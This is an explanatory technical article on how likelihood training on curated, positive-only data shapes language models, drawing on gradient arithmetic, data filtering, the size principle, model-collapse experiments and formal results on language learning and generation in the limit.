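# What language models learn from curated data that contains only positive examples

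## How a model is trained on examples of what to produce

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. It writes by adding one continuation to the passage and repeating the calculation. In likelihood training, developers collect a large body of text and adjust the model to give that text as high a probability as possible.

Every text in the collection is a positive example, meaning a text that training makes more probable. A negative example is a text that someone has marked as wrong or unwanted, and that training makes less probable or uses as a contrast. Standard likelihood training does not use negative examples. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) write in *The CRINGE Loss* that the standard method "treats all training data as positive examples". Developers still choose this data carefully and discard much of what they collect.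 How a model treats the discarded part depends first on the mechanics of training.

### Predicting the next token

A model works on tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each point in a passage, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are all above zero and sum to one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe a customer-support system that must choose between looking up an order, passing the case on, asking for clarification and refusing the request. Scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent.

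Training compares these probabilities with real text. The training program looks up the probability the model gave to the actual next token in a passage and records the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss, called the cross-entropy. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so lowering the total loss is the same as raising the probability of the whole text. The program calculates which way to move each of the model's parameters to reduce the loss, moves them all a small step, and continues with more text.

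The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If "tea" follows a certain phrase in 70 per cent of cases and "coffee" in 30 per cent, the model has the lowest loss when it gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Likelihood training pulls the model towards the target distribution, which is the distribution the training data in effect come from.

### What stands in for negative examples

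The training data doesn't label any continuations as wrong, but training still makes wrong continuations less likely. Token probabilities must sum to one, so when the observed token's probability rises, the combined probability of the other tokens falls.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) and *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) both derive the size of the effect. The loss is the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores, minus the score of the observed token. Its derivative with respect to a token's score is that token's current probability, minus one if it is the observed token. This derivative is the gradient, and training moves each score in the opposite direction.

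In a simple example, a model has a vocabulary of only three tokens and must continue the phrase "She drank a cup of". Early in training, it gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, "coffee" 0.3 and "Tuesday" 0.2. The next word in the training text is "tea". The last column shows the probabilities after one training step of size one, applied directly to the scores.

| Next token | Probability before | Gradient on the score | Probability after |
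|---|---|---|---|
| tea (observed) | 0.50 | −0.5 | 0.68 |
| coffee | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Tuesday | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Training pushes "coffee" down more than "Tuesday", even though "coffee" is a good continuation and "Tuesday" is nonsense, because the model assigned "coffee" a higher probability. The push depends on a token's current probability, not on whether the token is wrong or just did not occur in this passage. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this in terms of rewards. Cross-entropy amounts to a positive reward for the observed token and a reward of exactly zero for every other token, so the others are suppressed only because the probabilities must sum to one.

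An individual unobserved token can even gain probability. If the three probabilities had been 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the same step would have lowered the second to 0.67 and raised the third to 0.09, although the third token did not occur either.

Over many passages, "coffee" will sometimes be the token that follows the phrase, and its probability will recover. If a token never follows the phrase, training only pushes its probability there down. These pushes weaken as the probability shrinks, and it never reaches zero. If a filter had removed every passage about coffee from the data, training would only push down the probability of "coffee" after the phrase, as it does for "Tuesday".

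A language model uses the same parameters to produce scores in every context, rather than keeping a separate list of scores for each phrase. A training step on "a cup of" therefore also changes what the model predicts after "a mug of". This sharing lets a model give sensible probabilities to sentences that nobody has written before. It also means that the arithmetic of a single step is not enough to predict how a model will treat text that its developers removed from the training data.

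### Choosing tokens when the model writes

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate procedure called decoding picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.2 is picked about one time in five.

Developers can also set a temperature, a number that the program divides every score by before applying softmax. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of looking up the order from 64 to 87 per cent and leaves the refusal with about 0.1 per cent. A temperature of 2 lowers the probability of looking up the order to 45 per cent and raises that of the refusal to 8 per cent. Two other settings exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest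 group of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total.

These settings change the output without changing the model. The same model will look repetitive at a low temperature and inventive at a high one, so researchers need to hold the settings constant before they can attribute a lack of variety to the training data.

### The first stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and code the Allen Institute for AI has released in full, so a training run can be followed from start to finish. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and other documents. It then trained them on another 100 billion tokens with a larger share of mathematics, code and question answering, and after that on 50 or 100 billion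 tokens, depending on model size, to prepare them for long documents.

A pretrained model continues a text in the manner of its data, which is often not what a user wants. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with calendar facts and fragments of legislation. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model further on chosen prompts and answers. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, now computed on the tokens of the answer given the prompt. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which followed the Olmo 3 procedure, used 2.1 million examples at this stage, each with an answer to imitate and no bad answer for comparison.

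### How developers choose the data

Curation is any choice of what enters the training data. The most familiar form is dropping whole documents. The Olmo 3 team started with 252.6 billion web documents and discarded pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and pages that a language classifier did not recognise as containing English. This left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion. Deduplication mostly removes extra copies of a text, but it also changes the mix of the data, because a page that had appeared a thousand times now counts once.

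The team also built a quality classifier, which learned to distinguish sets of instructions, explanations and chat answers, labelled positive, from ordinary web text, labelled negative. The language model trains only on the pages that scored well. It receives neither the labels nor any record of the pages that scored badly.

Reweighting changes how often a text appears in training. Ettinger and colleagues raised the share of science, mathematics and software pages well above its natural level. They also repeated the best pages within each topic. In one example they give, the bottom 40 per cent of pages by quality are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times.

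Other methods act on single tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes loss masking, in which training ignores the loss at selected tokens but the model still reads them as context for later tokens. A stricter variant also replaces the selected tokens with a placeholder. *DataComp-LM* (2024) mentions an earlier system, RHO-1, that masks tokens it predicts are low quality. Training doesn't raise or lower any score at a masked token's position, so the token is neither a positive nor a negative example.

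In fine-tuning, developers often have a model write several answers and keep only those that pass a check, a method called rejection sampling. *Aryabhata* (2025), which describes a model for the mathematics part of an Indian engineering entrance examination, sampled four worked solutions to each question and kept those whose final answer was correct. For 31,470 questions none of the four was correct, so the check removed the questions that were hardest for the model from supervised fine-tuning, along with the wrong answers. Those questions were used in a later stage.

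All of these choices alter the target distribution. Suppose that a collection contains 60 per cent news, 30 per cent fiction and 10 per cent forum posts, and that a filter drops the forum posts. The training data are now 67 per cent news and 33 per cent fiction. A model that writes no forum posts matches this target, because the filter removed them. Mode collapse means that output is less varied than the target distribution, so a fair test for it here would compare the model's output with the filtered mix, not the original one. Shifts of this kind can accumulate when developers repeatedly filter a model's own output and train on the result.

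### Why a text may be missing

Three different causes can keep a kind of text out of the training data.

A kind of text can be missing from a training set by chance. If it makes up one document in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand documents has about a 37 per cent probability of containing none of it.

Rarity is different, although there is no sharp line between the two. If a kind of text makes up one document in a billion, a sample of a million documents will almost certainly contain none of it, and drawing another sample will not help. Specialist questions and unusual combinations of ordinary topics are often this rare.

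Finally, text may be missing from the training data because curators deliberately removed it. The web crawl used for Olmo 3 contained pages in many languages, but a language filter discarded those without English. Text removed this way may have been common and may have had nothing wrong with it.

A text may be absent from the training data because the sample happened to miss it, because it is rare, or because the developers removed it. Ideally, a model would respond differently in each case. It should be able to produce a valid text that the sample missed, and it may need to handle a rare one with more caution. How it should treat a removed text depends on why the developers removed it. However, the data doesn't label the reason for an absence, and the gradient is the same for all three.

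When a form does not appear where a learner would expect it, the learner can sometimes infer that it is not allowed. Such an absence is called indirect negative evidence. It is reasonable evidence when speakers avoid the form because it is wrong, but it is less reliable in curated data, where the form may be missing only because a developer had no use for it.

Filtering also seldom removes everything. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model, was trained on English documents containing occasional French phrases, and that researchers could still get basic French from it. A filter that works on whole documents can easily miss fragments like these.

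### Where negative signals enter

Preference training, which follows supervised fine-tuning, introduces negative examples. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected, and train the model to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This stage usually uses less data than supervised fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, used 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference training. Lambert points out that supervised fine-tuning works token by token, while preference training compares whole responses and shows the model what kinds to avoid.

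Reinforcement learning supplies negative signals in another way. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, the model writes its own solutions and a program marks them. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version in which a correct solution earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, and training makes correct solutions more probable and incorrect ones less probable. Rewarding correct solutions works much like likelihood training. In one of the paper's illustrations, rewarding the token "7" in a correct solution lowers the probability of "2", which could have led to another correct solution.

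Both methods penalize only answers that someone put into a pair or that the model wrote during training, so they will rarely penalize a kind of output that the model hardly ever produces. Some researchers have instead added negative examples to likelihood training itself, as Adolphs and colleagues did with an extra term in the loss.

### Three questions and the evidence on them

Most training still consists of raising the probability of chosen text, which raises three questions about the trained model. Does likelihood training favour narrow distributions, beyond the narrowing that curation causes? How much of the valid range can the model still produce or handle (its coverage)? And how does it treat an excluded case, meaning an input or output of a kind that curation removed?

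There are four kinds of evidence. Theorems establish what a learner can achieve from valid examples alone, under assumptions that real models only partly meet. In controlled removal experiments, researchers train models, usually small ones, with and without a certain kind of text, so they know what was missing. Studies of fine-tuned and released models cover systems that people use, but the behaviour of these systems may reflect several stages of training. In direct tests, researchers add negative examples to training and measure what changes.

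## Does likelihood training favour narrow distributions?

The claim that likelihood training favours narrow distributions can mean two things. The first is that when several sets of valid texts would explain the data, the smallest set makes the data most probable, which is true if the examples are random draws from the valid set. The second is that a trained model ends up narrower than its training data. The training objective does not imply this, but curation can narrow the data before training starts, and repeated curation can narrow it a great deal.

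### Why a smaller set makes the examples more probable

Suppose a learner sees three strings from an unknown language and considers only two hypotheses. The narrow hypothesis is that the language has 10 valid strings, and the broad one is that it has those 10 and 90 more. Each string the learner sees is drawn independently, with every valid string equally likely.

If the narrow hypothesis is true, each example had a probability of 1/10, so the three together had a probability of 1/1,000. If the broad one is true, each had a probability of 1/100, so the three together had a probability of 1/1,000,000. Both hypotheses allow all three examples, but three examples from the shared 10 favour the narrow one by 1,000 to 1. Each further example from the 10 multiplies the odds by ten. A single example from the other 90 rules out the narrow hypothesis, however many examples came before, because its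 probability under that hypothesis is zero.

Tenenbaum derived the general rule in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* and named it the size principle. If a hypothesis h allows |h| equally likely items, then n independent examples have a likelihood of 1/|h|ⁿ. The rule holds because probabilities sum to one, so a hypothesis that allows more items must assign a lower probability to each. The rule is also an exact form of indirect negative evidence. If the other 90 strings were valid, about nine in ten examples should have come from them, and none did.

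The evidence builds up slowly when the rival set is only slightly larger. If the two hypotheses are ranges of numbers, one 10 units wide and the other 12, three examples inside the narrower range favour it by only 1.7 to 1. Fifty examples favour it by about 9,100 to 1.

Cross-entropy gives the same ranking. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 10 strings has a loss of 2.30 per string, and one that spreads it over all 100 has a loss of 4.61. Giving all the probability to the three observed strings lowers the loss to 1.10, so this preference, taken to its limit, leads to memorisation. Tenenbaum points out that maximum likelihood always picks the smallest hypothesis that contains every example. This rule converges on the right answer with many examples but is extremely conservative with only a few.

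A Bayesian learner is less extreme. It gives each hypothesis a prior probability, multiplies this by the likelihood of the data, and uses the results as weights to average the hypotheses' predictions. In the example with 10 and 100 strings, a learner that starts with even odds gives each of the other 90 strings a 9 per cent chance of being valid after one example, and a 0.1 per cent chance after three. If the prior odds were 1,000 to 1 in favour of the broad hypothesis, the two hypotheses would be equally probable after three examples.

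People behave more like the averaging learner. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people random examples of a number concept and asked how likely other numbers up to 100 were to belong to it. Given 60, 80, 10 and 30, they accepted multiples of ten and rejected almost everything else. That range contains 10 multiples of ten, 20 multiples of five and 50 even numbers, so after four examples the size principle favours multiples of ten over multiples of five by 16 to 1, and over even numbers by 625 to 1. Given only 60, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. The averaging model fitted the ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit. A model that always used the smallest set scored 0.47, and one that ignored set size scored 0.74.

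A language model differs from both kinds of learner. Training produces one setting of the parameters rather than an average over many, and because strings share parameters, the model cannot treat each string separately. The size principle shows that the likelihood favours narrower distributions that fit the data, but not how strongly a particular network will favour them.

### The result depends on how someone chose the examples

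The 1,000 to 1 result assumes that the examples were drawn from the valid set, which psychologists call strong sampling. Suppose instead that someone draws strings at random from all 100 and asks a native speaker whether each is valid. The speaker approves the first three. Under both hypotheses, each of these strings had a 1/100 chance of being drawn and was certain to be approved, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. This is weak sampling, in which the examples rule out hypotheses that do not contain them but do not favour smaller ones.

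Real data often fall between the two. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee give the example of someone learning how strong beer is. The first four beers are all Australian, two of them the same brand, and all have 4.5 or 4.6 per cent alcohol. Four independent draws would be good evidence that all beer is about that strong. But these four are closely related, so a careful learner would not be surprised by a Belgian beer with 8.5 per cent.

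Navarro and colleagues write θ for the probability that an example is a genuine draw from the valid set, and treat the rest as weakly sampled. If there are |X| possible items and |h| of them are valid, each valid item has a likelihood of θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/|X|. The formula gives these odds for three examples and the sets of 10 and 100 strings, where the larger set contains every possible string.

| Share of genuine draws (θ) | Odds for the narrow set after three examples |
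|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 7 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 166 to 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

In two experiments, most people's judgements fitted a mixture of the two kinds of sampling, although the proportions varied widely from person to person. Standard cross-entropy has no term like θ. It sums the loss over all documents as if each were a fresh draw, so 50 near-copies of a page count as 50 pieces of evidence unless deduplication removes them.

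Deliberate filtering breaks the assumption in another way. Suppose that all 100 strings are valid, but a filter passes only the 10 shortest, which are also the 10 in the narrow set. Every surviving example then has a probability of 1/10 under both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many examples there are. If the filter also passed 10 of the other 90 strings, the broad hypothesis would give each survivor a probability of 1/20, and three examples from the original 10 would favour the narrow hypothesis by 8 to 1. How much evidence a string's absence provides depends on whether the filter would have let it through.

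Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, built this idea into a Bayesian model and tested it on people. In their first experiment, 100 students saw 20 small birds from an unexplored island, all with an invented property, "plaxium blood". Some students learned that scientists had sampled only small birds because they ran out of time. Others learned that the scientists had kept only animals that passed a screening test for plaxium blood. The students then judged whether other animals, from a sparrow to a lizard, would also have plaxium blood.

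Any animal could have passed the screening test, so the absence of lizards from that sample is evidence that lizards lack plaxium blood. If the scientists sampled only small birds, the sample could not have included lizards, so their absence is not evidence about them. Across four experiments, people extended the property less widely when the scientists had selected for the property than when they had selected for the category. Lawson and Kalish had found the same pattern in two experiments with 126 adults. However, Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the principle inconsistently, though more often when he made strong sampling explicit.

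The students could allow for the selection because the experimenters had described it to them. Likelihood training includes no such description, so a model that fits the surviving text well gives the missing strings little probability, whether they were invalid or a filter removed them. A valid string may also have low probability because it is rare, so low probability alone doesn't mean that the model has classed a string as wrong.

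### Learning by the shortest description

The size principle needs a list of hypotheses and a way to weigh them. An older idea supplies both by measuring how long each hypothesis is when written down. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) uses this idea to explain how children could learn the limits of grammatical rules without being corrected.

The learner looks for the grammar that gives the shortest total description of what it has heard. That description consists of the grammar itself and the observed sentences encoded using the grammar. The best code for a sentence with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so probable sentences get short codes. A grammar that allows any words in any order is short, but it makes every real sentence improbable, so the encoded sentences are very long. A grammar that merely lists the observed sentences gives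 them short codes but is itself long, so the shortest total description comes from a grammar between these two extremes.

In the example with 10 and 100 strings, encoding a string takes 3.3 bits under the narrow grammar and 6.6 under the broad one. If stating the restriction to 10 strings adds 50 bits to the grammar, the narrow grammar gives the shorter total description only once there are at least 16 examples. Choosing the shorter description is equivalent to using the size principle with a prior that halves a grammar's probability for each extra bit in it.

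Hsu and colleagues apply the argument to the contraction of "is". English speakers say "He's taller than she is" but not "He is taller than she's". A rule that allows contraction everywhere is simpler, and every correct sentence is consistent with it. But it assigns probability to sentences that never occur, which makes the encoding of the sentences that do occur longer. Over enough text, this extra length exceeds the length of stating the exception. How much text the learner needs depends on the length of the exception, how often the forbidden form would otherwise be expected, and how often the relevant context occurs. Earlier estimates by Hsu and Chater for various English constructions ranged from a few months of exposure to more than a lifetime.

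The theorems behind the argument concern an ideal learner that considers every pattern a computer could produce. If the shortest program that generates the language is K bits long, the total probability that the learner gives to ungrammatical next words over an endless stream of text is expected to be at most K/ln 2. For a million-bit program, that is at most about 1.44 million wrong words. Because the total is finite, the expected number of errors per word must approach zero as the text continues.

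The expected number of times that the learner gives the actual next word less than 1/f of its true probability is also bounded. It is at most K/log₂(f/e), for any f above e (about 2.72). For the same language and f = 1,000, this is about 117,000 times. The ideal learner therefore stops producing invalid text without losing the valid text, and it needs no negative examples.

No real system can run this learner, because its calculations are uncomputable. The bounds on grammatical errors also assume that the input contains no mistakes. More importantly for curated data, the theorems cover text from any process that a computer could carry out, including one in which people write and a filter then deletes some of the writing. An ideal learner with enough filtered text would learn to predict that text. It would treat a construction that the filter always removes in the same way as one that speakers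 never use.

### What the loss charges for missing and leaked probability

Likelihood training favours the smallest set that fits all the data, so it does not favour leaving part of the data out. The KL divergence from the target distribution p to the model's distribution q is the average of ln(p/q) over texts drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy, the training loss, equals this divergence plus the entropy of the target, which measures how unpredictable the data are. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can lower the cross-entropy only by lowering the divergence. A model narrower than its data therefore always has a higher loss than one that matches them.

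Exchanging p and q gives the reverse divergence, a different quantity that averages ln(q/p) over texts the model generates. It weights errors by how often the model generates a text, whereas the forward divergence, which likelihood training uses, weights them by how often the text occurs in the data.

Suppose a model matches its data perfectly except that it gives 1 per cent of its probability to texts outside the data. Every real text then has 0.99 times its correct probability, so the loss rises by ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats per example (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Now suppose another model gives a probability of one in a million to a type of text that makes up 1 per cent of the data. That probability is too low by a factor of 10,000, which adds 0.01 × ln 10,000, or 0.092 nats, to the average loss. All other texts become slightly more probable as a result,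 which lowers the loss by 0.010 nats. The net increase is about 0.08 nats, eight times the increase for the first model. If the second model gave this type of text a probability of exactly zero, its loss would be infinite.

The table shows the penalty in both directions. The leaked type makes up one millionth of the data, instead of none of it, so that every figure is finite.

| Error | Forward divergence (likelihood training) | Reverse divergence |
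|---|---|---|
| The model gives 1 per cent to a type that is one in a million in the data | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| The model gives one in a million to a type that is 1 per cent of the data | 0.082 | 0.010 |

The difference matters when a model cannot match its data exactly. Suppose there are five texts, numbered 1 to 5, and the data are half copies of text 1 and half copies of text 5. A crude model can only spread its probability evenly over consecutive texts. If it leaves out text 1 or text 5, half of the data get a probability of zero and the forward divergence is infinite. It therefore does best by covering all five, with a divergence of 0.92. It then writes text 2, 3 or 4 in 60 per cent of cases, although none of them appeared in the data.

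The reverse divergence is infinite for a model that covers the middle, because the model would write texts with zero probability in the data. The divergence is lowest, at 0.69, when the model writes only text 1 or only text 5. Every text it writes is then in the data, but half of the data is missing from its output. Reinforcement learning often uses a divergence in this direction, by rewarding the model's own answers and penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, so losses of variety at that stage are not evidence about likelihood training.

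A model with limited capacity that is trained to maximise likelihood thus tends to assign probability to text outside its data before it omits any large part of the data. The objective does not control where that probability goes. Depending on how the model shares its parameters between contexts, it may go to valid sentences that nobody had written, to nonsense, or to cases that a filter removed.

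Likelihood training penalises a model much less for underestimating the probability of rare text. If a type of text makes up one in a million of the data and the model gives it a probability of one in a billion, the loss rises by only about six millionths of a nat. A model with limited capacity can lower its loss more by predicting common text better, so in practice it may lose many rare types. A small training set can also reduce variety, as controlled tests of fine-tuning show.

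### How curation narrows the target

Curation changes the target distribution. If a filter keeps a text x with probability w(x), the remaining text has a distribution proportional to p(x) × w(x), where p(x) is the original distribution. Only the ratios between the acceptance rates matter, so a filter that keeps 90 per cent of one type of text and 60 per cent of another produces the same mix as one that keeps 9 per cent and 6 per cent, although the first keeps ten times as much text.

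Suppose that developers train a model on the kept text, have it write new text, apply the same filter and train the next model on what passes. If each model matches its data exactly, the second round multiplies the distribution by w again. After T rounds, the distribution is proportional to p(x) × w(x)ᵀ. If the filter accepts one type of text at a rate of 0.9 and another at 0.6, the ratio of the first type to the second grows by a factor of 1.5 in every round.

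| Rounds of selection | Type accepted at 0.9 | Type accepted at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |

The filter accepted the second type more often than not, and nobody marked it as wrong. Each model had a divergence of zero from its own training data, so none showed mode collapse. Yet by the tenth round, one of the two types had almost disappeared.

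Two types with the same acceptance rate keep their relative shares through any number of rounds. Selection therefore concentrates the output on the types with the highest acceptance rate but does not reduce it to a single text. Fresh data can stop the concentration early. If half of each round's training text comes from the original, unfiltered collection, the split in this example settles at about 59 to 41.

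### Tests of training on a model's own output

Chance can narrow a distribution even when nobody selects the data. A random sample of a model's outputs may miss a rare type. A learner that copied the sample's frequencies would assign that type zero probability, and no later generation trained only on such output could recover it.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested a loop of this kind. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement data set, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. When they kept none of the original text, later models predicted real text worse, but the decline was minor when they kept 10 per cent of it in every generation. The models' output became less varied, shifting towards text to which the first model assigned high probability, but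 later generations also introduced errors, writing sequences that the first model would hardly ever have produced.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which a user picks a favourite from several outputs and the next model trains on the favourites. They prove that repeating this drives the average preference score towards its maximum, even though the model trains only on positive examples and is never given the scores. In their experiments with images, the loop also amplified biases in the scoring. Their theory shows that the loop is more stable when every round includes some real data.

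Both results depend on what happens to the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares training each generation of models only on the previous generation's output with training it on that output plus all earlier data. Error on real data grew from one generation to the next when new output replaced the old data. Adding the new output to the old data kept the error bounded, both in a proof for linear models and in experiments with models of language, molecules and images.

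Two papers from 2025 weaken that reassurance. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained each generation on a fixed-size sample from the growing collection, since developers cannot afford to train on ever more text. The error rose slowly instead of staying level. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proves, for a simplified regression problem, that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

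Most of these tests track the average error on real data. Rare types contribute so little to that average that a model could lose many of them with the error barely changing. A stable error therefore does not show that the model still covers the rare types.

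## What theorems say about learning from valid examples alone

The size principle assumes that the examples are random draws from the valid set. An older line of theory makes no such assumption and describes what a learner can achieve when every example is valid but the examples may come in any order, including the least helpful one. In this theory, a language is a set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. The learner knows a numbered list of candidate languages that includes the true one.

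### Identifying the language

In 1967, the computer scientist E. Mark Gold described learning from examples as a game. An opponent secretly picks one of the candidate languages and shows the learner its strings one at a time. The opponent may repeat strings, but must eventually show every string in the language and may never show one from outside it. After each string, the learner guesses the language, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right. The learner has identified the language in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some point on, even if it doesn't know that it has reached this point.

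Gold proved that for some very simple lists of candidate languages, no learner can always settle on the correct one from valid examples alone. Suppose every string is the letter "a" repeated some number of times. The candidates are all the finite sets of these strings, plus the infinite language that contains all of them. An opponent who chooses the examples shows "a" again and again until the learner guesses the language that contains only "a". The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail when that is the true language. The opponent then adds "aa" and repeats the two strings until the learner guesses the language that contains just those two, and does the same with "aaa" and every longer string. Over the endless game the opponent shows every string, so the true language is the infinite one, but the learner has guessed a finite language infinitely many times.

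A learner that always guessed the infinite language would avoid this trap, but it would be wrong whenever the true language was finite, and no example would ever correct it. The basic difficulty is that positive examples can contradict a guess that is too small but never one that is too large.

In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify. Each language in the collection must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its strings that no smaller candidate inside that language fully contains. If the learner is a computer program, there must also be a procedure for listing each tell-tale. Once the learner has seen a language's tell-tale, it can guess that language without risking that the true one is a smaller candidate inside it. Gold's infinite language has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings is itself a candidate.

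Every finite list of candidates meets Angluin's condition, but many familiar infinite lists do not. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, note that Gold's result applies to the regular languages, which very simple machines can recognise. They also give a short proof that no learner can identify an unknown arithmetic progression, such as 3, 7, 11, ..., if the candidates include both progressions that continue forever in one direction and progressions that continue forever in both directions.

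### Producing new valid strings

A language model has to write valid text, but it doesn't have to identify the language it has learned. Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task to generation. After each example, the learner must write a string that the opponent has not yet shown. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it writes belongs to the true language. All the candidate languages are infinite, so there is always a new valid string to write.

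They proved that one method succeeds for every countable collection, that is, every collection whose languages can be put in a numbered list. A simple collection of sets of numbers, similar to one in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the proof. The first candidate is the broad language B, which contains every positive whole number. The others are the narrow languages N₂, N₃, N₄ and so on. Each Nₙ contains the numbers from 1 to n and all the powers of ten, so N₃ contains 1, 2, 3, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on.

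A candidate is consistent if it contains every example so far. A generator that writes strings from the first consistent candidate on the list fails if the true language is N₃. Every example from N₃ is also in B, so B stays consistent forever, and the generator could keep writing invalid numbers such as 7.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method favors smaller languages. They call a candidate language critical if it contains every example seen so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also does.

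1. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays critical. Only finitely many candidates come before it. Any of these that does not contain the whole true language lacks at least one of its strings, and stops being consistent when the opponent shows that string. The earlier candidates that remain all contain the true language.
2. The critical candidates are nested. Each one is consistent, so every later critical candidate must lie inside it.
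3. In round t, the generator looks at the first t candidates and writes a new string from the last critical one. Once the true language is critical and among those t candidates, the last critical candidate is either the true language or a language inside it, so every string the generator writes is valid.

The generator never learns which of the nested languages is the true one. It writes valid strings because it keeps moving to smaller languages, but it can lose nearly all of its coverage this way. Suppose the true language is B and the opponent counts upwards.

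| Round | Example shown | Last critical candidate | Number written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | N₂ | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | N₃ | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | N₄ | 1,000 |

Each new example rules out the narrow language in use, and the method moves on to the next narrow language. Every number it outputs is valid because B contains all numbers. But after nine rounds it has output only nine of the first hundred million numbers, and apart from the 2 it will only ever output powers of ten. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this to mode collapse and left open whether another method could be both valid and broad.

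### Validity and full coverage together

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) answers this question for a large class of generators trained on random examples. The examples are drawn independently from a distribution that gives every string in the true language some probability. A trained generator's support is the set of strings it could ever write. The generator is valid if its support contains only unseen strings from the true language, and has full coverage if its support contains all of them. The paper proves that if no learner can identify the languages in a collection, which is the case for most collections of interest, no generator in this class can reliably achieve both validity and full coverage as the number of examples grows.

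The collection of B and the narrow languages shows why. Suppose that, in Gold's game, some generator eventually achieved both validity and full coverage for every language in the collection. The opponent shows numbers from N₂ until the generator's support is exactly the unseen part of N₂, which must happen at some point because N₂ may be the true language. The opponent then shows 3 and continues with numbers from N₃ until the support is exactly the unseen part of N₃, then does the same with N₄ and so on. In the endless game the opponent shows every number, so the true language is B. But infinitely often, the generator's support contained only numbers from a narrow language and omitted almost all of B, which contradicts the assumption that it eventually achieved full coverage.

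The generator could instead keep B as its support. It would then have full coverage if the language is B, but would write invalid numbers forever if the language is N₃. Any finite set of examples that fits B also fits some narrow language, so no number of positive examples is enough to determine whether the language is B or a narrow one.

The general proof turns a successful generator into a learner that identifies the language. It requires a program that can decide whether a string is in the generator's support. For a model that writes one token at a time, the program can check that the model gives each token in the string a probability above zero, given the tokens before it. The learner adds the examples already seen to the support and compares the resulting set with each candidate language on a growing list of test strings. It guesses the first candidate that agrees with the set on all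 of them. Every wrong candidate that comes before the true language eventually disagrees on some test string. If the generator had reached validity and full coverage, this learner would identify the true language, which is impossible for these collections.

Later work by Charikar and Pabbaraju and by Kalavasis and colleagues removed the condition about testing the support. Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that a generator whose support eventually stops changing still fails, even if it may omit any finite number of valid strings.

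Negative examples remove the obstacle. If the true language is N₃, labeling 4 as invalid rules out B, N₄ and every larger narrow language, and the positive example 3 rules out N₂. Gold showed that a learner can identify the true language in any countable collection when every string eventually appears with a correct label. The learner guesses the first candidate on a list that agrees with all the labels so far, and each wrong candidate eventually contradicts a label. Kalavasis and colleagues used this to build a generator with both validity and full coverage for every countable collection.

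They take this as theoretical support for using human feedback after pretraining. But the theorem assumes far more feedback than developers collect. Gold's learner eventually sees a label on every invalid string, whereas preference training penalises only the rejected answers in a limited set of pairs. Experiments are needed to show how much those pairs help.

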